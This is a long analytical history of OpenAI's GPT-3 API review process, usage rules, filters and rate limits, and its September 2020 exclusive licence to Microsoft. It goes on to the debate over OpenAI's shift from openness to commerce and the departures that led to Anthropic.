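Developers filled out a form for what OpenAI came to call pre-launch review. OpenAI has since retired the form, but a late version, dating from after the company replaced its monthly plans with pay-as-you-go prices, is still online. On that version, applicants gave a LinkedIn profile and a company website, confirmed that they had read the use-case guidelines, and described the product in no more than five lines. They stated how much text a user could enter, how much the model could return, what kind of customers they had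 and what safeguards they had built. They also had to send a video of up to two minutes for each feature, including at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. A bicycle maker, for example, could film someone asking its tool whom to vote for and the tool replying that it can only help with bicycles.

OpenAI said it would usually respond within two business days by approving the request, refusing it or asking for more information. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, jkane asked whether reviewers cared how original or compelling an idea was. An OpenAI employee replied that the review was mainly about safety, that a high-level summary of the system was enough, and that the company tried to give feedback with refusals so that developers could change their products.

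OpenAI quickly checked a developer's own account of a product. This would catch careless developers and plainly unsuitable ideas, but a dishonest applicant could submit a video of one product and launch another. OpenAI therefore depended on what it could find out after launch.

### Why OpenAI preferred narrow applications

The reviewers' question about open-endedness mattered most because an open-ended application could let people bypass the rest of the gate. In the extreme case, a website would pass whatever a visitor typed straight to GPT-3. OpenAI would have vetted only the developer, but anyone who found the site could make full use of the model without joining a waiting list.

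The developer of the bicycle tool, by contrast, writes nearly all of the prompt. A visitor types one short question and gets about 75 words on bicycles, which is of little use to a spammer or propagandist. Reviewers can also predict the tool's output fairly well, which they could not do for the empty box.

The safeguards OpenAI suggested in September 2020, such as human checks, filters and limits on length or topic, all moved an application in this direction. According to *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), by March 2021 OpenAI required measures such as rate limits, user verification and testing, or human review before an application could go live.

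To get approval, developers had to give up much of the versatility that made GPT-3 interesting. The restrictions most affected people who wanted to build general writing assistants or conversational programs.

### What OpenAI approved and refused

OpenAI's use-case guidelines listed uses it almost always approved, uses it decided case by case and uses it did not allow. The Packt handbook *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021) warned developers that a favourable listing did not guarantee approval, because OpenAI judged every application individually and only a review could settle the matter. The book's sample project answered questions only from a file its developer had supplied, and Tingiris placed it among the uses OpenAI almost always approved. The bicycle tool works the same way, so its chances of approval are good.

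OpenAI approved summarisers case by case. A developer in *Confused with the use case guideline* quoted it as sometimes approving those that accepted a paragraph of up to 150 tokens, about 110 words, and blocked unsafe output. The limit seems odd for a tool meant to shorten long texts, but OpenAI presumably worried that a larger input box would give users room to insert their own instructions and turn the summariser into a general text generator. Developers could also get around the limit. After asking for clarification, the same developer concluded that a tool might take 600 tokens and summarise them in four separate requests. In jkane's thread, another developer wondered whether people could avoid the rule by uploading a document and asking questions about it.

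Writing tools caused similar confusion. In June 2021 a developer asked, in *Can i Launch an app for blog content creation?*, about a tool to help a small team write its blog. The answer from the forum was that the tool could suggest ideas but could not write whole posts or work as a general text generator. The developer asked what the point was, since the team could rewrite the suggestions and publish them anyway. The rule does make sense as a way to slow mass production, because someone still has to write each post, but it was an annoyance for a team that had no intention of mass-producing posts.

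OpenAI was even stricter about chatbots. According to the guideline quoted in *Safety guidance*, OpenAI occasionally approved social chatbots, provided they were not meant as companions and the developer could reliably keep them to a few named topics. One developer complained in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* that the rules seemed arbitrary and had changed when the product was half built. Someone replied with OpenAI's list of risks, which included false medical information, racist persuasion and encouragement of self-harm. The developer answered that a character in a game was unlikely to mislead anyone about medicine, and suspected that OpenAI banned romantic conversation to avoid bad publicity.

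The objection about games has some force, since the harm a chatbot can do depends a lot on where people use it. But another developer in the thread had run a general-knowledge chatbot without a filter and found that it produced replies defending the use of racist words every time the question came up, and a game character could do the same. OpenAI surely cared about publicity, but that does not show that the listed risks were a pretext.

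OpenAI banned some uses altogether. Shevlane lists political applications, adult content, posting to social media or news sites, and dealing with people in sensitive settings such as psychiatry and credit checks. OpenAI also treated some ordinary jobs as risky, including writing articles to rank well in search engines and sorting tweets by political sentiment. Harish learned in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?* that an approved product did not have to name GPT-3 but could not mislead users into thinking a person was replying.

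OpenAI had not raised concerns about these uses with GPT-2, though GPT-2 could probably have done several of them. Shevlane suggests that companies pay attention to the risks they can do something about. With GPT-2, OpenAI could only decide when to publish the model, so it had little reason to list bad applications in detail. He acknowledges that GPT-3's greater ability and the extra time to think may also explain the longer list.

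OpenAI revised the guidelines four times in 2021, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2026). In February it made clear that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts. In March it added detailed requirements for the case-by-case uses, and in August it added rules on generating code.

In November 2021 OpenAI added content guidelines that applied to generated text in any application. The guidelines banned nine categories of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware (OpenAI, 2021). OpenAI presented much of this as a clarification of existing policy. It banned adult content because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and said it intended to allow acceptable uses in some categories as the system improved. It dropped the waiting list the same week, so it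 was about to have many more unvetted users.

### Filters, quotas and rate limits

OpenAI gave developers a free content filter that labelled text safe, sensitive or unsafe. A developer could run GPT-3's output through it and show users only what passed. OpenAI set the filter to be cautious, so it wrongly flagged more harmless text. These errors matter little to the bicycle maker, which can tell the customer to telephone instead. They would be a nuisance in a novel-writing tool, because characters in novels often have unpleasant experiences. The filter protected only the users of developers who switched it on, since the API itself returned the model's unfiltered text.

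OpenAI set three kinds of limits on text. A token quota capped how much a whole account could use in a month, and developers could apply for more. Token limits capped the length of a single input or output. Rate limits capped how often one user could request text. In the thread about blog tools, a forum member quoted the maximum for those tools as 9 generations a minute and 135 an hour, so a user generating at full speed would reach the hourly limit in 15 minutes.

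A person drafting a blog post would rarely notice these rate limits, but they would slow a program producing text in bulk. One user working round the clock could still collect 3,240 pieces of text a day, and more with several accounts, so the limits worked best when combined with short outputs and checks on who the users were.

### After launch

In March 2021, nine months after opening the API, OpenAI reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and that tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform. Many of them had no background in AI or software engineering. So only a small percentage of the developers OpenAI had admitted had a live application. The figures do not show how many of the others had been refused permission to launch, and many had probably never meant to launch anything.

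GPT-3 was by then generating 4.5 billion words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through 120,000, so OpenAI would have needed 37,500 people to read it all. Cameron told Shevlane that the company wanted technology to do 95% of the monitoring. OpenAI built classifiers to look for particular kinds of text, including political content, in case someone used GPT-3 to write propaganda for an American presidential election. It could also check automatically that an application still sent the prompt OpenAI had approved.

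Staff looked at some applications themselves. Robin described a regular meeting of people from policy, safety and other teams, who sometimes asked a developer for test accounts and tried to make the product misbehave. If they tested the bicycle tool this way, they would probably start with questions unrelated to bicycles.

AI Dungeon was an open-ended text adventure game in which players typed whatever they liked and GPT-3 continued the story. In April 2021 it emerged that some players were using it to generate sexual stories about children. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and the company asked the game's makers to add a filter. Some players then complained about their privacy and about false alarms, such as the filter flagging an "8-year-old laptop". Robin said that OpenAI had anticipated problems with political content but was "somewhat surprised by" this case.

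OpenAI's strongest sanction was to end access. In September 2021 NDTV reported that it had cut off Samantha, a chatbot built by Jason Rohrer. Rohrer publicly urged anyone planning to use GPT-3 to stop, and accused OpenAI of destroying people's "life's work". Shevlane expected OpenAI to prefer asking for changes, as it had with AI Dungeon, because banning a use it had previously allowed would disrupt its own customers. A developer who could not or would not make the changes had to rebuild the product on another model, such as one of the smaller ones EleutherAI had released. If it lost access, the bicycle maker could keep its manual, its prompt and its customers' questions, but the tool would stop working until the company moved it to another model.

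## September 2020: the exclusive licence to Microsoft

On 22 September 2020, a little over three months after OpenAI opened the API, it and Microsoft both announced that Microsoft had licensed GPT-3, which gave Microsoft much more than API access. The two companies described the deal in different terms.

### Two announcements of one deal

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, announced that the company was teaming up with OpenAI "to exclusively license GPT-3". He presented the deal as a chance to expand Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, in a way that "democratizes AI technology", and said he wanted researchers, entrepreneurs, hobbyists and businesses to be able to use the platform. Although the licence was exclusive, he also wrote that realising GPT-3's benefits would take more effort than any one large technology company could supply.

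OpenAI (2020) announced in three short paragraphs that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services". It said the deal had "no impact" on access through the API, where customers would go on building as usual. It did not use the word "exclusive" or mention democratisation.

The announcements do not contradict each other, since Scott also said that the API would continue. But someone who read only OpenAI's version could have thought that OpenAI was still free to sell the same licence to another company, such as Google. OpenAI did use the word "exclusive" later. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes an OpenAI statement from October 2025 that Microsoft "continues to have exclusive IP rights".

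Scott seems to have used "democratizes" to mean that more people would be able to use AI through Microsoft's platform. Researchers had been used to freer access. The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3* pointed out that Google, Facebook, OpenAI and others had published earlier language models that ran on one machine with a single graphics processor, whereas GPT-3 was too big to move easily even from one cloud to another. The licence could make GPT-3 more widely available in Scott's sense while leaving OpenAI and Microsoft in control of it.

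### What exclusivity covered

It was not obvious what Microsoft had acquired if API customers would notice no change. A Microsoft spokesperson told Statt, in *Microsoft exclusively licenses OpenAI's groundbreaking GPT-3 text generation model*, that the company had unique access to GPT-3's "underlying code". According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020), this meant Microsoft could embed, repurpose and modify the model as it pleased, while everyone else could only send it text and receive the output.

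"Code" is a loose word here, because the program that runs GPT-3 is useless without the weights, and neither company mentioned weights in its announcement. Microsoft must have been able to use them, though, because by May 2021 its engineers had fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 and were running it on their own service. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Azure and ran the API there, so the weights were already on Microsoft's machines. The licence gave Microsoft the right to use them, which a cloud company ordinarily does not have over what its customers store.

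| | API customers | Academics in OpenAI's programme | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send text to GPT-3 and get text back | Yes, once admitted; paid from October 2020 | Yes, once admitted; free | Yes |
| Use the underlying technology directly | No | No | Yes |
| Modify the model | Only through services OpenAI chose to offer | Only through services OpenAI chose to offer | Yes |
| Build products on it | Yes, through the API and after OpenAI's review | The programme was for research | Yes, directly; the companies announced no review by OpenAI |

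Other companies could still sell products that used GPT-3, but they depended on OpenAI's prices, quotas and rules, while Microsoft could build the model into its software. Customers were fairly relaxed at first. Alan Walton of Latitude, which made AI Dungeon, told Tech Brew's *Microsoft Will Exclusively License OpenAI's GPT-3 Model* (2020) that the day of the announcement was a "normal Tuesday". Miles Feldstein, a founder of the email-writing startup OthersideAI, did not expect major changes either, but predicted that Microsoft would use GPT-3 to build a competitor to his product.

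The exclusive licence made little difference to small startups, which could not have run GPT-3 themselves. It mattered more to companies such as Amazon and Google, which had the computers to run the model and the customers to sell it to.

### Known terms and reported terms

Neither company published the agreement in 2020 or announced what Microsoft had paid, how long the licence would last, or whether OpenAI could cancel it. The companies confirmed that Microsoft could use GPT-3 in its own products, that the API would continue, and that the licence was part of the partnership they began in 2019. Only Microsoft said that the licence was exclusive, and its spokesperson provided the detail about the underlying code.

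Microsoft may never have paid a separate price for the GPT-3 licence. According to court exhibits that GeekWire examined shortly before the 2026 trial, Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019, with an option for a second billion, bought exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. If so, Microsoft had paid for at least some right to GPT-3 before OpenAI trained it. GeekWire summarised the licence rather than quoting it, so it is unclear how much of the September 2020 deal the 2019 agreement already covered.

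There is better evidence that the licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI). In July 2019 OpenAI had planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies". Neither company repeated this limit in September 2020, but OpenAI later stated on its website that AGI "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", and that its own board would decide when it had reached AGI. Elon Musk's *Complaint* (2024) against OpenAI quotes both statements.

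Fortune (2024) described the term differently, reporting that by OpenAI's account the licence would expire once OpenAI achieved AGI. Microsoft would then lose GPT-3, whereas if the licence only excluded AGI, Microsoft would keep GPT-3 but not receive the later system. OpenAI's own wording fits exclusion better. Either way, the term was meant to stop one company from owning the most powerful future systems, and it did not affect what Microsoft might do with GPT-3 in the meantime.

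### From preferred partner to exclusive licensee

In 2019 the companies had described Microsoft as OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercialising new technology, which left room for others. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that week that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that the purpose of licensing was to pay for its work on AGI. Dynamically Typed, a newsletter, saw the September 2020 licence as part of that plan. If Brockman described the terms correctly, OpenAI had no obligation to license GPT-3 to Microsoft.

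Microsoft had wanted OpenAI as more than a large cloud customer. In a confidential memo of June 2019, which GeekWire reported from the trial, Scott and the finance chief, Amy Hood, asked Microsoft's board to approve the investment. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead in training AI models and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. Without OpenAI, he wrote, Microsoft had gaps in experience and talent that would make its own programme slow and risky. Working directly with the largest language model in the world was more likely to help close those gaps than an API account.

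In an excerpt from *Empire of AI*, Hao reports that people in Dario Amodei's safety-minded group were surprised by how much Altman had promised Microsoft in return for its investment. They worried that these commitments would make it much harder to prevent the deployment of a model that turned out to be unsafe.

Brockman's statement is some evidence against this, because a company that is not obliged to license a model can hold back a dangerous one. But he was reassuring a reporter, and the staff Hao describes were reacting to terms the public had not seen. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, among the exhibits GeekWire examined, is relevant to part of the dispute. Microsoft had approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Investors voted on these in proportion to their contributions, and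 Microsoft had contributed 85%, which gave it an effective veto.

This supports Amodei's recollection, reported by the New Yorker, of finding a clause that let Microsoft block a merger. It does not confirm the fear about deployment, since the decisions GeekWire lists do not include releasing or withholding a model. Musk's side also chose the exhibits to support its case. Still, the staff had reason to think Microsoft had more influence than the phrase "preferred partner" suggested.

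### What Microsoft did with GPT-3

Microsoft announced its first product feature using GPT-3 on 25 May 2021, at its annual developer conference, eight months after licensing the model. The feature was part of Power Apps, a tool that lets office workers build simple software with little or no programming.

Power Apps has its own formula language, Power Fx, based on Excel formulas. Microsoft's *From conversation to code* gives the example of someone building a shopping app who types "find products where the name starts with 'kids'". GPT-3 turns the request into a formula that keeps only the products whose names begin with the four letters "Kids". It offers several formulas, and the user picks one. The Power Apps team had fine-tuned GPT-3 for this task with colleagues from Microsoft Azure and added filters for inappropriate output. Charles Lamanna, who ran the product, argued that a model confined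 to writing formulas was less likely to go wrong than one answering open-ended questions.

OpenAI's reviewers preferred narrow applications like this one and would probably have approved it easily. It was also a modest use of a model whose possibilities Scott had called "limited only by the ideas" people brought to it. Microsoft may have started small partly because of cost. Eric Boyd, a Microsoft vice president, said it had been unclear whether anyone could run such a large model at an acceptable price in a real business.

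A more ambitious product followed in June, when Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub opened a limited preview of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot ran on Codex, an OpenAI model derived from GPT-3. OpenAI released Codex through its API in August 2021, according to its court filing against Musk (OpenAI, 2025). GitHub's preview therefore opened about six weeks before other API customers could build on the same model. The companies did not say whether the September 2020 licence covered Codex, but Microsoft's early access evidently extended beyond GPT-3.

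On 2 November 2021 Microsoft began offering GPT-3 itself to its cloud customers. In *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*, it promised the security, private networking and capacity that some large businesses had found lacking in OpenAI's API. As *GPT-3 for All* noted, these customers could use the model but not modify it.

OpenAI had licensed GPT-3 for Microsoft's "own products and services". The phrase covered both features like the one in Power Apps and selling access to the model through Azure, which is a Microsoft service. VentureBeat had described the 2019 arrangement similarly, with OpenAI licensing technology for Microsoft to package and sell. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told GeekWire in 2020 that the licence was a sensible division of labour because Microsoft was better equipped for licensing than OpenAI.

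Microsoft controlled access to GPT-3 separately from OpenAI, admitting customers by invitation and only if they had a well-defined use and a plan for using the technology responsibly. It monitored customers for misuse and offered filters for requests and responses, which a video game maker could set more loosely than a bank. OpenAI dropped its waiting list sixteen days later, so for a time developers could get access to GPT-3 more easily through OpenAI than through Microsoft.

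### Whether the licence fits the safety argument

In June 2020 OpenAI had argued that offering GPT-3 through an API was safer than publishing the weights, which it could not take back. In September it licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, giving the company access to the model itself that it had refused to everyone else. The licence contradicted OpenAI's argument if the argument was that nobody outside OpenAI could be trusted with GPT-3.

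But OpenAI had argued only against a public release, which is very different from licensing the model to one company. OpenAI knows who Microsoft is, can set conditions by contract, and can sue if Microsoft breaks them, none of which is possible with an anonymous person who has downloaded a file. The licence brought spammers no closer to getting the weights. The risk of theft probably rose very little, because the model was already on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft's conduct up to November 2021 also counts in OpenAI's favour, since it started with a narrow feature and then let in outside customers cautiously.

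This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft should be the only licensee. Google or a university could also have signed a contract. OpenAI had shared GPT-2 with outside researchers under such contracts, but for GPT-3 it offered academics only API accounts.

Microsoft's investment explains OpenAI's choice of licensee much better than the risk of leaks does. OpenAI could correctly argue that every additional holder of the weights is another chance for them to leak. That is a reason to keep the number of holders small, but not a reason to choose a software company that wanted to sell the model over a laboratory that wanted to study it.

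Exclusivity may even have made OpenAI's restrictions less effective, because companies that could not license GPT-3 had more reason to build rival models, which might come without those restrictions. Jay Alammar, a machine-learning instructor, told Tech Brew that large language models had too much unpredictable potential for the big cloud companies to leave them to OpenAI. The effect was probably small, since Google was already building large models and was, by Scott's own account, ahead of Microsoft.

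It is also unclear who would check Microsoft's work. By 18 September OpenAI was promising to review every API application before it went live. Four days later, neither company said whether Microsoft's products would go through the same review or who could stop one that failed it. Cutting off Microsoft would have been riskier for OpenAI than cutting off an independent developer such as Jason Rohrer, because Microsoft was its largest investor, supplied all its computing and could veto changes to its structure. Microsoft's executives discussed the perception that the company was "effectively owning" OpenAI at a meeting in October 2020, according to notes that GeekWire found cited in a court order.

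## The charge that OpenAI had turned from openness to commerce, 2020 to 2021

On 24 September 2020, two days after Microsoft announced its exclusive licence, Elon Musk replied to a Twitter user's complaint about the deal: "This does seem like the opposite of open ..." Musk had helped found OpenAI and left its board in February 2018. CNN (2020) reported that other Twitter users also thought the deal contradicted OpenAI's aim of making its work accessible to all.

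In his two sentences, Musk accused OpenAI of secrecy and of dependence on one investor, and either accusation could be true without the other. Other critics said that OpenAI had used safety as an excuse to sell its technology, and that a few companies were gaining control of something everyone would need. OpenAI has good answers to some of these criticisms but poor answers to the rest.

### Criticism before the API

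The journalist Karen Hao published a long investigation of OpenAI in MIT Technology Review in February 2020, four months before the company released the API. She spent three days at its office and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees. In the passage quoted in *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, a thread on a forum for effective altruists, she reported a "misalignment" between what OpenAI said in public and how it worked in private. She wrote that competitiveness and "mounting pressure for ever more funding" had worn away its founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) drew on her article to describe a company buckling under its own ambition.

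Many of Hao's sources insisted on anonymity, some because they feared retaliation, so readers could not judge their motives. But she was describing OpenAI before it had anything to sell. If she was right, the pressure to make money came before the API and led to it.

Musk responded to the article by calling for more transparency and regulation. He also said his confidence in Dario Amodei "for safety is not high", according to Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism*. Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, spoke for the staff who thought the company was releasing GPT-3 too freely, and the remedy they wanted was incompatible with Musk's.

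### The founding promise

OpenAI's founding announcement encouraged its researchers to publish but did not promise to release every model. Its founding legal document came closer to such a promise, with a commitment, quoted in Big Technology's *After Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*, to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This wording gave OpenAI a lot of discretion, but most readers would take it to mean that OpenAI would normally publish its technology, with some exceptions. OpenAI did not publish any of the eight versions of GPT-3 it had trained.

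The company's best reply is that its founders never expected it to stay fully open. In March 2024, after Musk sued the company, OpenAI (2024) published some of the founders' early emails to make this point. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails and others that came out in the lawsuit.

The founders had discussed withholding work before OpenAI existed. In June 2015 Sam Altman proposed a plan to Musk that included "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk answered, "Agree on all". That November Altman suggested bylaws requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

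The most important exchange took place on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, when Musk forwarded a message to his colleagues. The sender, whose name is redacted in the published version, had told Musk that making AI open source would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse, and had pointed him to *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within the hour. He took the post to be about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes far more capable in a very short time. If that happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. So as OpenAI got closer to its goal, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit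 from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

Musk replied five minutes later: "Yup".

In the main text of its 2024 post, OpenAI ended its quotation from Sutskever's email just before the bracketed words, though it published the whole email alongside. The omitted words are awkward for the company, and Big Technology concluded from them that OpenAI's openness had been "mostly a recruiting tactic". That goes a bit far, since Sutskever was explaining why to keep sharing for now, and a policy can have more than one reason. Still, OpenAI was attracting researchers partly by being open while its chief scientist expected the openness to end.

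OpenAI was partly open about this expectation. In March 2016 Greg Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at Wired, who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that doing so was best in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology", and that OpenAI would always give away the benefits. Musk approved the answer too ("Sounds good").

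The emails are a strong reply to Musk, who can hardly say that OpenAI misled him about whether it would always publish everything. They are a weaker reply to researchers who took lower pay to work somewhere open, or to members of the public who trusted the name, because those people had not seen the emails. OpenAI had broken no explicit promise to them, but it had benefited from an impression of openness that its founders knew was temporary.

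### A turn, a step or an old plan

If the founders always meant OpenAI to become less open, the company could say that it was carrying out their plan in June 2020. The business scholars Legenvre and Autio similarly argue that OpenAI was never meant to be purely open source and that its main purpose was to stop a few large technology companies from controlling AI.

But GPT-3's release does not fit the plan in Sutskever's email very well. He worried that a well-equipped laboratory might learn to build a dangerous system, so he proposed to stop sharing the science. OpenAI did roughly the reverse with GPT-3. It published a detailed paper that showed other laboratories how well large language models worked, and withheld the finished model, which mattered more to spammers and potential competitors.

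OpenAI also did not treat GPT-3 as the kind of AI that Sutskever had in mind. It licensed the model to Microsoft under an arrangement that covered only technology short of AGI. Big Technology pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI needed to be close enough to AGI to justify secrecy, but far enough from it to keep earning money for Microsoft. OpenAI could answer that Sutskever had described a gradual change, with no date on which sharing would stop. That is a fair reading, but it would allow almost any model to count as close enough to AGI to withhold.

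The commercial side of the decision has a separate history, beginning in 2017. OpenAI had originally planned to raise $100 million, but says it realised early that year that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. In July, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. Nine days later, Brockman set out a sequence in which OpenAI would remain a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018, and become a government project at some unknown date.

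Musk took part in these discussions. According to a timeline that OpenAI published during the lawsuit, he demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive, and in September 2017 he set up a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose). OpenAI rejected his terms. OpenAI chose this evidence to defend itself, but Brockman's messages from the time also show that he, Sutskever and Musk doubted that a nonprofit was still the right structure.

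By 2017 OpenAI's leaders expected to become more secretive and to need a business, but they had not planned to sell access to a language model. As late as July 2019 the company said that building a product would mean changing its focus. According to MIT Technology Review's report *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model*, Altman began telling staff over the following months that OpenAI needed to commercialise its technology. OpenAI started building the API around January 2020.

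On this evidence, the secrecy of June 2020 continued a shift that had been under way for years. The product, however, was a recent change of direction, and nothing in the emails of 2015 and 2016 pointed to it.

### Safety as a pretext

The suspicion that OpenAI was citing danger to conceal a business plan began with GPT-2. On 23 September 2020, MIT Technology Review wrote that many people had speculated in 2019 that OpenAI was withholding the model partly so it could license it later.

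The speculation was probably wrong about GPT-2, because OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, four months after Microsoft's investment, when it had a strong reason to withhold anything it could license.

GPT-3 is a harder case because OpenAI never published it. But "pretext" implies a hidden motive, and OpenAI listed the need for revenue first among its reasons. A critic would have to argue that the other reasons were insincere and that OpenAI would have run the service in the same way without them.

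One way to test this is to look for precautions that lost OpenAI business. Some of its measures don't help here because they also served its commercial interests. Withholding the weights protected sales, and quotas made the model harder to copy. The waiting list turned away paying customers for more than a year after OpenAI began to charge, but a company short of computers might have needed a waiting list anyway.

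The limits on what customers could build are better evidence, because a company that cared only about revenue would have been more accommodating, at least in the short run. People who wanted a lot of text, such as marketers filling websites and social media accounts, were obvious customers, but OpenAI refused many of them. It also refused companion chatbots, which use a lot of tokens because they keep users talking. It made AI Dungeon, an existing customer, add a filter that angered the game's players.

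A cynic can still reply that strict rules might pay for themselves later, because large companies prefer a supplier whose product is not in the news for generating abuse. Some of the rules probably did. This explanation is hard to disprove because it could account for nearly any precaution OpenAI took.

The order of events is more damaging to OpenAI. It opened the API in June and announced its review of every application later, by September. If preventing misuse had been the main reason for choosing an API, the review would probably have come first. OpenAI also launched the API over the objections of its safety staff.

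The need for money seems to have determined that OpenAI would sell GPT-3 and roughly when, while concern about misuse affected whom it sold to and what customers could do with the model. The accusation is therefore too strong if it means that OpenAI did not care about misuse, but a milder version is more defensible.

### Microsoft's benefit and Microsoft's control

MIT Technology Review objected to the licence on the grounds that OpenAI was supposed to benefit humanity and was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world". Slashdot's *Elon Musk, Others, Criticize Microsoft's Exclusive License for OpenAI's GPT-3* relayed a report of a related complaint from some users, who had thought OpenAI's mission was to make technologies like GPT-3 widely available.

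WinBuzzer reported that OpenAI had repeated to The Verge that access through its API would continue. This shows that the word "simply" was unfair, since startups and academics were also using GPT-3, though the assurance did little for people still on the waiting list. OpenAI's reply became more convincing as the service grew.

OpenAI could also point to the $1 billion that Microsoft had invested in return. Without that money, GPT-3 might not have existed. Part of the investment was credit for Azure, Microsoft's own cloud service, so Microsoft would get some of it back as business. That is a normal commercial bargain, and a reasonable one for a laboratory that needed computers. It is harder to reconcile with Brockman's 2016 draft for Wired, in which he wanted the benefits of all OpenAI's research to go to "the world rather than any one institution".

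Musk used "captured" to mean controlled. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the accusation in February 2023, calling OpenAI "effectively controlled by Microsoft". Altman replied the next month that most of what Musk had said was untrue, and said, "We're not controlled by Microsoft". Both were partly right, judging by what has since become public about the 2019 agreement. Microsoft could block a merger or a change of structure, but nobody has shown that it could order OpenAI to release or withhold a model.

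Musk had warned against dependence on Microsoft before he began complaining about secrecy. In September 2016 Altman sent him draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing over three years for $10 million. In return OpenAI would try out Microsoft's tools and promote them to other researchers. Musk wrote that this made him "feel nauseous". He wanted no contract, so that either side could leave at any time. He accepted the deal after Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement and agreed that either side could end the deal at will.

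By 2020 OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider was also its largest investor and the only licensee of its best model. OpenAI had much less freedom to leave than Musk had insisted on in 2016, so this part of his complaint was consistent with his earlier position.

Musk may have been right about the danger of relying on one company, but his own alternative would have made OpenAI just as dependent on Tesla, which he ran. In early 2018, according to OpenAI, he forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and called the suggestion "exactly right".

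### Control of a general technology

A language model that can summarise, translate and write code might become part of a great many products, and MIT Technology Review raised concerns about who would control such systems. The most advanced methods needed so much computing that only the wealthiest companies could afford them, which gave those companies outsize influence over research and over algorithms that affect everyone. Some experts wanted governments to pay for more AI research at universities, but the United States had struggled to organise it. OpenAI had seemed to offer another way, free of both corporate and government money, but the licence suggested that it no longer did.

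OpenAI's leaders had recognised years before that staying competitive would require much more computing power. In a June 2017 update to Musk, Sutskever wrote that universities had once been able to compete with Google because a large cluster of computers helped only with running many experiments at once, which was not a great advantage. He said that researchers had since learned to use hundreds of processors on a single experiment, and that the smallest cluster that could keep a laboratory competitive had become 10 to 100 times larger.

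This is also the best defence of what OpenAI did. If only a few organisations can afford to train the largest models, refusing Microsoft's money would have left one fewer. Altman had proposed the project to Musk in May 2015, arguing that somebody would build advanced AI anyway and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Two rival groups are better than one, and the API let thousands of small developers use a model that none of them could have built.

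The API let others use GPT-3, but OpenAI kept control of it. When the founders wrote about spreading the technology, they were concerned with power. In his draft of the founding announcement, Altman opposed leaving AI "concentrated in the hands of the few", and in April 2016 Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI to keep AI's power from being "controlled by any one company or person".

Publishing the weights would have helped less than many critics assumed, because most of the organisations able to run GPT-3 were large companies. But OpenAI could have licensed the model to several of those companies, or to universities, without publishing the weights.

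Of all the criticisms, this one is the best supported as a description of what was happening. It is weaker as an accusation against OpenAI, because the cost of training would have concentrated the technology in a few hands whatever OpenAI did with GPT-3. But OpenAI freely chose to grant the exclusive licence, which somewhat increased that concentration.

### The departures that led to Anthropic

Toward the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues left OpenAI. They founded Anthropic, an AI company that presented itself as more concerned with safety. In May 2021 it announced it had raised $124 million. The founders have seldom described the departures as a protest against the commercialisation of GPT-3, although many people have since treated them as one.

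In a 2022 interview excerpted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, Daniela Amodei said that she and her co-founders had wanted to form a group to make a "focused" research bet on AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on. Dario Amodei gave a similar answer in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), saying that he and his colleagues had believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that models would keep improving with more computing power and that scale alone would not give them good values. He added that they trusted one another and wanted to work together. He did not mention Microsoft or the API.

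He later said more bluntly that he had left because he lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not because of technical disagreements, according to The Decoder. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that there was no point in arguing with someone "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", as Business Today (2026) reported.

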